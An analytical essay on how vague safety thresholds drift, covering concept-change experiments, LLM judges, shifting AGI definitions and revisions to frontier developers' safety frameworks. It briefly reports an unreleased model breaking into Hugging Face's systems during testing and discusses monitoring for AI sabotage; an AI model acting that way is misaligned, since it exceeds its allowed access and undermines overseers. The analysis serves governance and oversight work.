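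The change occurred even when the experimenters warned participants about it, or told them to stay consistent and paid them for doing so. When threatening faces became rare, people also saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected harmless ones. When blue dots became more common instead, people's concept of blue narrowed.

The same influences that produce hysteresis may also produce this effect. Wilson (2018), in *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*, argued that the effect arises if each judgment depends slightly on the last few items and answers. For example, after a long run of purple dots, a dot in the middle of the color range looks blue by contrast.

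Later studies have found the effect with other people and materials. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes an experiment in which Sean Devine and colleagues had 419 young women judge whether pictured bodies were overweight. As thin bodies became more common in the series, the women called more bodies overweight that they would otherwise have considered normal. Devine and colleagues also began testing older people in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, and reported in 2022 that older people showed a weaker effect than younger adults for both colors and ethical judgments.

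It is still unclear how far the effect extends. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, ask whether it works the same way in every domain or depends on people's existing beliefs about social categories. A researcher has also nominated the 2018 experiments for replication in FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* and called for collaborators. The evidence is stronger for dots than for research proposals, though judging proposals is more like a safety review.

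The most important limit is that the effect depends on feedback. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, such as weapons in luggage. They become more reluctant to call an unclear item a target, whereas participants who saw few blue dots became more willing to call a dot blue. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, traced the difference to whether people learned if their answers were correct. People widened the concept when they got no feedback and became more reluctant to apply it when they did.

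An official who reviews AI systems usually learns that nothing terrible happened after she approved a release, but she almost never learns whether a release she blocked would have caused an accident. This lopsided feedback could make her slower to call the next release dangerous.

The effect of prevalence also depends on whether clear cases are becoming rarer or more common. If developers fix the worst faults in their models, reviewers may start treating smaller faults as serious and report that safety has not improved. If models become more dangerous, clear cases of danger become more common and reviewers' concept of danger will probably narrow, so a system that would have alarmed them three years earlier may seem ordinary.

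### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models, and these judges can show order effects too. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few labeled examples before asking it to label a new item. The model favored labels that were common among the examples or came near the end. A judge with the same bias would tend to repeat its earlier verdicts, because after 57 verdicts of "safe enough" in one conversation, that label would be both common and recent.

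Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and an early version of Claude in only 24 percent. These models are now far out of date, and neither study used a sorites series. A developer can test a current model on such a series by having it judge the 100 releases in ascending order, in descending order, and each in a separate conversation. The verdicts from separate conversations cannot depend on the order if the judge has no other record of its earlier answers.

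Even if a judge's answers don't depend on the order of the items, someone has to choose a threshold. Égré notes that a classifier typically calculates the probability that an item belongs to a category, and that the cutoff for applying the label depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, an official should block any model with more than a 10 percent probability of being dangerous.

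### What carries over to a review committee

People in these experiments classify items seconds apart and lose little by making a mistake, whereas a committee may wait months between AI systems, and its verdict can cost a company a great deal of money. The contrast with recently seen items should fade over those months. The committee's last verdict stays on file, and members who voted for release 57 may not want to admit that they should have stopped earlier. Persistence is therefore more likely than contrast in a committee, although experiments with colored squares cannot establish this.

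Some evidence from real decisions supports the first half of this argument. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. Loan officers and baseball umpires showed similar reversals. Chen and colleagues attributed these mainly to a mistaken belief that long runs of the same answer are unlikely. The reversals were stronger when cases came close together and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate, so a committee with months between cases and strong incentives should be less prone to them.

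Forgetting could also weaken contrast. If the official remembers all 57 earlier releases equally well, release 58 is 29 steps beyond their average. If she remembers only the last ten, release 58 is 5.5 steps beyond their average, and release 90 will also be 5.5 steps beyond the average of the ten before it. Release 90 will seem no more unusual than release 58 did, because her reference point moves with each release and hides the growing total.

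Since warnings and payments did not keep Levari's participants consistent, an agency should change its procedure rather than just tell reviewers to be careful. It could give some reviewers the files on releases 40 to 60 in random order, without dates, version numbers or earlier verdicts. If these reviewers reject release 55, which the committee approved when it saw the releases in order, the order may have affected the original decision. Reviewers will sometimes guess which models are newer from the models' abilities, but they will have no earlier vote to defend.

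The agency could also ask newcomers to judge only the latest release. It would need several of them, because people disagree even about fairly clear cases. In a study by the psychologist Gerald Fisher that Égré describes, 200 people looked at 15 drawings changing gradually from a man's face into a girl holding a mirror. Even for the first drawing, 29 of them saw the girl first. If 60 percent of all suitable newcomers would call a release dangerous, a majority of a five-person panel would call it dangerous only about 68 percent of the time. Newcomers would not be influenced by the committee's past votes, but they may have become used to powerful AI outside the agency.

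Another group could start with a system that everyone agrees is unacceptable and work down. If it first accepts release 50, while the group working up accepts every release through 64, the verdicts on releases 51 to 64 depend on the direction of review. The agency should then decide those cases by how bad each kind of mistake would be, without treating either group's answer as correct.

The agency can detect slower changes by including the same past case in every round of review. Suppose 20 percent of reviewers call release 30 dangerous in one year and only 5 percent do so three years later. If no new evidence about release 30 justifies the change, and the panels are large enough to rule out chance, the reviewers' standard has probably moved.

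## Shifting definitions of AI, AGI and dangerous capability

Reviewers who gradually stop calling release 30 dangerous have changed their standard without deciding to. People also change standards deliberately, by redefining a word or rewriting a policy, and sometimes they are right to. People have redefined the word "intelligence" many times.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligence once machines have it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think* (1979) how critics replied that this was not thinking whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers. That year the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said that his words had been "Intelligence is whatever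 machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording could harmlessly describe a research field that moves on from problems once it has solved them, but Tesler's implies that no machine could ever be intelligent, whatever it did.

Hofstadter also guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, when an early version of IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought. Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, won a match against Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

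Go was the next test. In 1997, a New York Times article suggested that if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, but it could only play Go. In 2023, an amateur beat another leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a blind spot, so even superhuman results did not guarantee a solid understanding of the game.

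The Turing test is less narrow. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years the average questioner would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2025, with each questioner talking to a person and a program at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, questioners took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Some critics now object that the test only measures imitation, but the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block were making similar arguments around 1980, before machines passed.

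### Why people change a standard

Someone accused of moving the goalposts may have learned that a test was a poor proxy for what they cared about. Hofstadter, for example, stopped believing that chess required thought, but he didn't change his view of what thought is. Changing a test for this reason is justified if the person can explain what the test was supposed to reveal and show that the machine lacks it.

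People may also raise a standard to avoid a consequence. Suppose the official requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 80 percent of the hacking problems. A model scores 81 percent, and the developer argues that the problems are unrealistic and the line should be at 90. The argument may be correct, but the developer would probably not have looked for it if the model had scored 60. The official could reasonably ask for a more realistic test and keep requiring the safeguards until the model has taken it.

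An apparent change in definition may only be disagreement over a vague word. Two people can know every result a model has achieved and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. People who complain of moved goalposts are often comparing one person who proposed a test years ago with another who rejects the result today. Hofstadter is a useful example because he both proposed a test and later rejected the result.

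Reassessing a past case can reveal changes in a definition's wording as well as changes in the reviewers. If new wording changes the verdict on an old system, the people who changed the wording should be able to say what they learned about that system or the test.

### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI with the broad abilities of a person. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The charter does not specify how to count work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages. If these are roughly the jobs that software could do without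 a robot, a system that outperformed people at all of them would still fall short of "most" work, whether counted by jobs or by wages.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. They graded systems by their performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" AGI equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person, "Competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, and "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, with two more grades above that. They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging, and thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

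Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measured this with ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. An average can hide such a gap. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90 percent, though an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle in most jobs.

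Others argue that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the case in 2023. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues did so in *Nature* in early 2026, arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either.

| Definition | Is a leading system of late 2026 AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not if physical work counts. Otherwise it depends on how much work the system can do unsupervised |
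| DeepMind's levels | Yes at the Emerging level, and probably at the Competent level if the list of tasks does not put much weight on learning from experience |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not if it clearly falls short in even one of the ten abilities |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. We would expect this if "AGI" is vague and models improve gradually.

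Reporters covering the launch gave different versions of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Fortune recalled it as performing "all economically valuable work" at least as well as people, while The Next Web (2026) gave "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's charter has "most" where Fortune has "all", so a long series of models could count as AGI under the charter but not under Fortune's version.

Some of the dispute about Astra comes from a lack of evidence. Axios noted that nobody yet knew how well it could do advanced work in the real world without critical errors. Months of use will help answer that, but they will not settle the definitional question of whether "most work" includes manual jobs such as plumbing.

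### The AGI clause

For several years, a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to Willison, the resulting agreements meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to conclude early that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft a reason to disagree.

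The companies tried to make the definition more precise. According to documents The Information reported on in December 2024, they had agreed the previous year that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to check than the charter's definition but a poor proxy for general intelligence. A very popular narrow product could earn that much, and a highly capable system might not if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

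In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 date limited how much the panel's decision could change. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

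Two months later, in April 2026, Microsoft published terms that removed the need for a decision. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The companies were able to replace a vague word with dates and amounts of money because they had used the word only to decide who got what and when.

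Brockman welcomed the AGI era just over four months after that. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler. A declaration in 2025 would have been a move in a business dispute, whereas by September 2026 it did OpenAI little harm and was good publicity. This does not show that Brockman would have been more cautious under the old contract.

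### Anthropic's revisions

A safety framework describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The wording of these thresholds also has consequences, and the company that bears those consequences usually chooses the wording. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the easiest to follow over time because it includes a log of every version since September 2023, with reasons for the changes.

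The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought the abilities it had described required the stricter safeguards. The revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline for full evaluations by three days, and it now lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

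In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons. It split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating entry-level research work and the higher one by dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of safeguards by the time it had models at the level below.

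The most awkwardly timed change came on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic decided that its "ASL-3" security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from tricks that defeat the safeguards than from theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but a company that had just found it could not meet its own standard might have made it at the same time, and outsiders could not easily distinguish the two cases.

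In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

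Anthropic loosened its policy by keeping thresholds and weakening what follows from crossing them, not by redefining danger. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly kept the word "AGI" but removed its consequences. Anthropic was at least open about the change, and it tightened other parts of the policy. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust must approve the report.

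### Doubling the rate of progress

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to settle on wording while models improve. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest models had reached the lower of the two thresholds, and that this took more subjective judgment than it liked.

In the new policy, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold for automated research. The bar is now much higher, because the company would have to find that its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI had dramatically accelerated progress. But under the old policy, crossing the lower threshold mainly obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk that models might pursue goals of their own. The new policy has a separate threshold for that risk, which is arguably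 lower, since a widely used model reaches it as soon as it is "plausible" that the model could carry out serious sabotage.

"Dramatically accelerated" also needed several attempts. Anthropic first described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is harder to double, since twice as much research effort may not produce twice as much progress. It gave an example in which developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring the gain of two:

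9 × 9 = 81 times

In July Anthropic changed the wording again to deal with a case in which AI does much of the work but overall progress does not speed up. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9 times to 3 times, but AI tools keep it at 9. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, because two years of gains at 3 times a year multiply to 9. But Anthropic also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, so the yearly gain would still have to reach 81 times (9 × 9) to count as a doubling.

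Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may remain steady. This is reasonable, and comparing with a past rate gives a baseline that does not change with every release. But a company where AI does most of the research could stay below this part of the threshold for a long time, even though its staff might understand less and less of the work. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

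### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it reduced the ratings to two thresholds, High and Critical. Fortune (2025) reported this as a move from a limit of "medium risk" to allowing "high risk" models. The rules probably loosened less than this suggests, because the old ratings took safeguards into account and the new ones describe a model's abilities before safeguards. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* still requires a model that reaches High to have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk before release, so the vague word now applies to the safeguards instead of the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology.

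OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It had rated several of its models medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it could release them, so a slightly more persuasive model could have been rated too high to release. OpenAI said it would instead limit the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. Those measures may work against some misuse, but they do not set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to stop.

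At the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. It had to do so in August 2026, because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing, and Astra seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold for hacking. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that most of the document dated from 2023.

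OpenAI's immediate changes made its safeguards stricter. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It required stronger barriers between its models and the internet. For its more capable models, it also began monitoring all training of that kind and all testing with tools, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running what it monitors. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in this way because it had underestimated the model.

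In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold under its existing wording. OpenAI did not raise the threshold to avoid this result, which counts against the cynical view that developers always redefine a danger once a model gets close. But OpenAI also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and it released Astra to a limited group two days later. The release therefore depended less on whether Astra was Critical than on how OpenAI interpreted "sufficiently", which is also a vague term.

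On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any major frontier training run. It said it was still working on a framework to codify its own practices.

### Google's revisions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies were looking at similar technology, so the models alone cannot explain these opposite decisions. Google also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

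Google's threshold for help with hacking changed less obviously. In February the threshold was help that would cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. In April Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level and that a later version of Gemini might reach the threshold within months. In September it changed the threshold to help that would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling.

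The new wording is closer to what matters, since a tenfold saving could lead to a great deal of harm or very little, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Without a model that Google has judged under both versions, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change raised or lowered the threshold.

### Keeping track of changes

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying it, and that outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from sensible adaptation without a log of changes and reasons. Anthropic's log helps, but it gives only the company's own reasons. Developers could also apply both the old and the new wording to the same few past models and publish the results. If Astra were no longer rated Critical under OpenAI's next framework, for instance, readers would see that the threshold had risen.

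Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it may also discourage them from making strict ones.

Legislators can avoid that problem by defining the danger themselves. A company can revise its own definition whenever it likes, but only legislators or regulators can change a legal one. OpenAI already has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles legal definitions in other documents.

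## Deciding when a line of models has crossed a threshold

Even if the wording of a threshold stays the same, someone has to decide when a model meets it, and that model is often only slightly more capable than one that did not. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In a document dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Both judgments can be right, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about how fast a line of models is improving.

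### What has to double

The threshold is met if a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, which the company does not think is close, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would "at baseline". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out two further conditions for the doubling. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, so a doubling that came only from hiring or extra computing power would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can count the threshold as met when it either observes or expects such a doubling.

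In this wording, "plausible" applies to the cause of the doubling, not to the doubling itself. Anthropic therefore cannot wait for proof that AI caused a doubling, but the wording is less helpful when it is only plausible that the pace has doubled, as was the case in the summer of 2026.

### From a staff survey to 1.97

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

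METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. An evaluator who checks only for the last step in a series can miss considerable danger at the steps before it. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change early.

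Anthropic did so in its next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering events up to July 15. It said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. It rated the risk from automated research as low, though a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating than before.

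Anthropic was less sure in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

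In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence available in November as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

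"Less than a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If normal progress were 10 points a year on some index, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times that rate would be 0.3 points a year, which nobody could measure reliably. Putting a number in the threshold removed doubt about what a word means, but there are still borderline cases because of doubt about the measurement.

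### Choosing the baseline

METR also examined the acceleration itself between August 12 and October 29, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates varied a good deal with the choice of data and method, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report:

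| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| An earlier estimate, before the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Without data on unreleased models, outsiders see progress only when a company launches something. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

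The baseline matters because Anthropic had improved its models comparatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger against its own past pace. Suppose one company used to gain 10 points a year while the industry gained 14, and the company now gains 20. Its pace has doubled, but it is only about 1.4 times the industry's. More testing would not determine which comparison is right, because that depends on a decision about what the threshold is for.

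Separating the effect of AI from everything else is harder still. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. If the pace has doubled and the guess is right, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by only about 1.7. The pace would then be double the old one, but not double what Anthropic would have managed without AI, and Anthropic's policy mentions both comparisons.

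Estimates of productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagreed.

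Neither figure measures the pace of progress. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. But a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and all ten may fail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's result as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower because it was about well-specified tasks, which have answers that someone can check, and much research is not like that.

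### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced its decision in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of it. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

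In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

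The two documents are consistent because the pace of AI research can double without any one model having caused it. In the same way, a town's population can start growing twice as fast without any one newcomer being responsible.

The effect of the determination is less clear. Anthropic has said that it is "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes a plan called "eyes on everything", under which it would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threatening behavior by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models share the company's aims. But it will not promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry if other companies do not.

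### Judging the trend instead of the model

Suppose a developer releases a model every month, and each model normally gains 1 point on some index. AI then doubles the pace to 2 points per model. An official who asks whether the latest model is dangerously better than the last will probably say no every time, since a 2-point step is small and hard to measure. If she instead asks whether progress has sped up, she can compare a gain of 24 points over the year with the usual 12. She does not have to find the model that crossed the line, and the developer cannot answer her by pointing out that the latest model is hardly different from the last.

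She also avoids having to decide how large each step is. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8, so scores on this test did not rise with each new model.

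The sorites can still arise in another form, because it is hard to believe that the pace had doubled by July 16 if it had not by July 15. But an official can set the dates when she reviews the trend, whereas the developer chooses how small to make the steps between releases.

A limit on pace also does not limit how capable models become. A company that kept its pace at 1.9 times the baseline for three years would make 5.7 years of normal progress without reaching double the baseline pace. Anthropic's other test, whether a model could replace its whole research staff, covers part of this gap, but only at a very high level of ability.

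The biggest drawback is delay. In the example, six months after the pace doubles, the gain over the past twelve months is 18 points, or 1.5 times normal. It reaches 24 only after a full year, when the company has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. An analyst can look for a change of direction sooner, but with fewer models to go on. The delay is a good reason for Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects, and Anthropic acknowledges that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

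Forecasts reduce the delay but are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could only study records and interview staff, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models.

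Anthropic's reason for secrecy is understandable, but a company could use the same arrangement to declare too late that a threshold had been met, and readers would have no way to tell. The company could give dated forecasts to an outside evaluator, who could publish them once they no longer helped competitors. Readers could then check how accurate earlier forecasts were before relying on the next one.

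### OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking applies to one model at a time. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that a model meets it if it can either break into many well-defended systems through unknown flaws or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

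On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in several days of testing that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", as quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated Critical needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore isolated Astra's test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and stopped any work on it that did not meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place.

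OpenAI still described its evidence as "preliminary" on August 18. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was Critical, 25 days after it had begun to act on that possibility. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

A rating like this is easiest to check when successive models differ widely in ability. Suppose an outside evaluator has two models attack the same simulated company network many times. If the older model never breaks in and the newer one always does, the verdict is the same wherever the threshold is set between those two results. If they succeed in 45 and 55 percent of runs, people will have to argue about where the threshold is. Even the clearer result would be limited evidence for a Critical rating, because OpenAI's definition requires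 success against many systems and the evaluator tested only one.

A jump between two finished products may also look gradual to the developer, which produces many intermediate versions of a model during training. The success rates of these versions may rise little by little. The developer has to decide during training when to add safeguards, so a comparison between finished products comes too late.

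### Early warnings

An early-warning level is a threshold set below the point of danger so that a developer has time to prepare. METR uses the term for Anthropic's research threshold, so it could think that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold in July and still agree that the risk of catastrophe was low. Google's early warning level for hacking works similarly.

The distance between the warning and the main threshold should depend on how fast models improve, how often testers check them and how wrong the tests might be:

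warning level = threshold − (improvement per update × updates between tests) − measurement error

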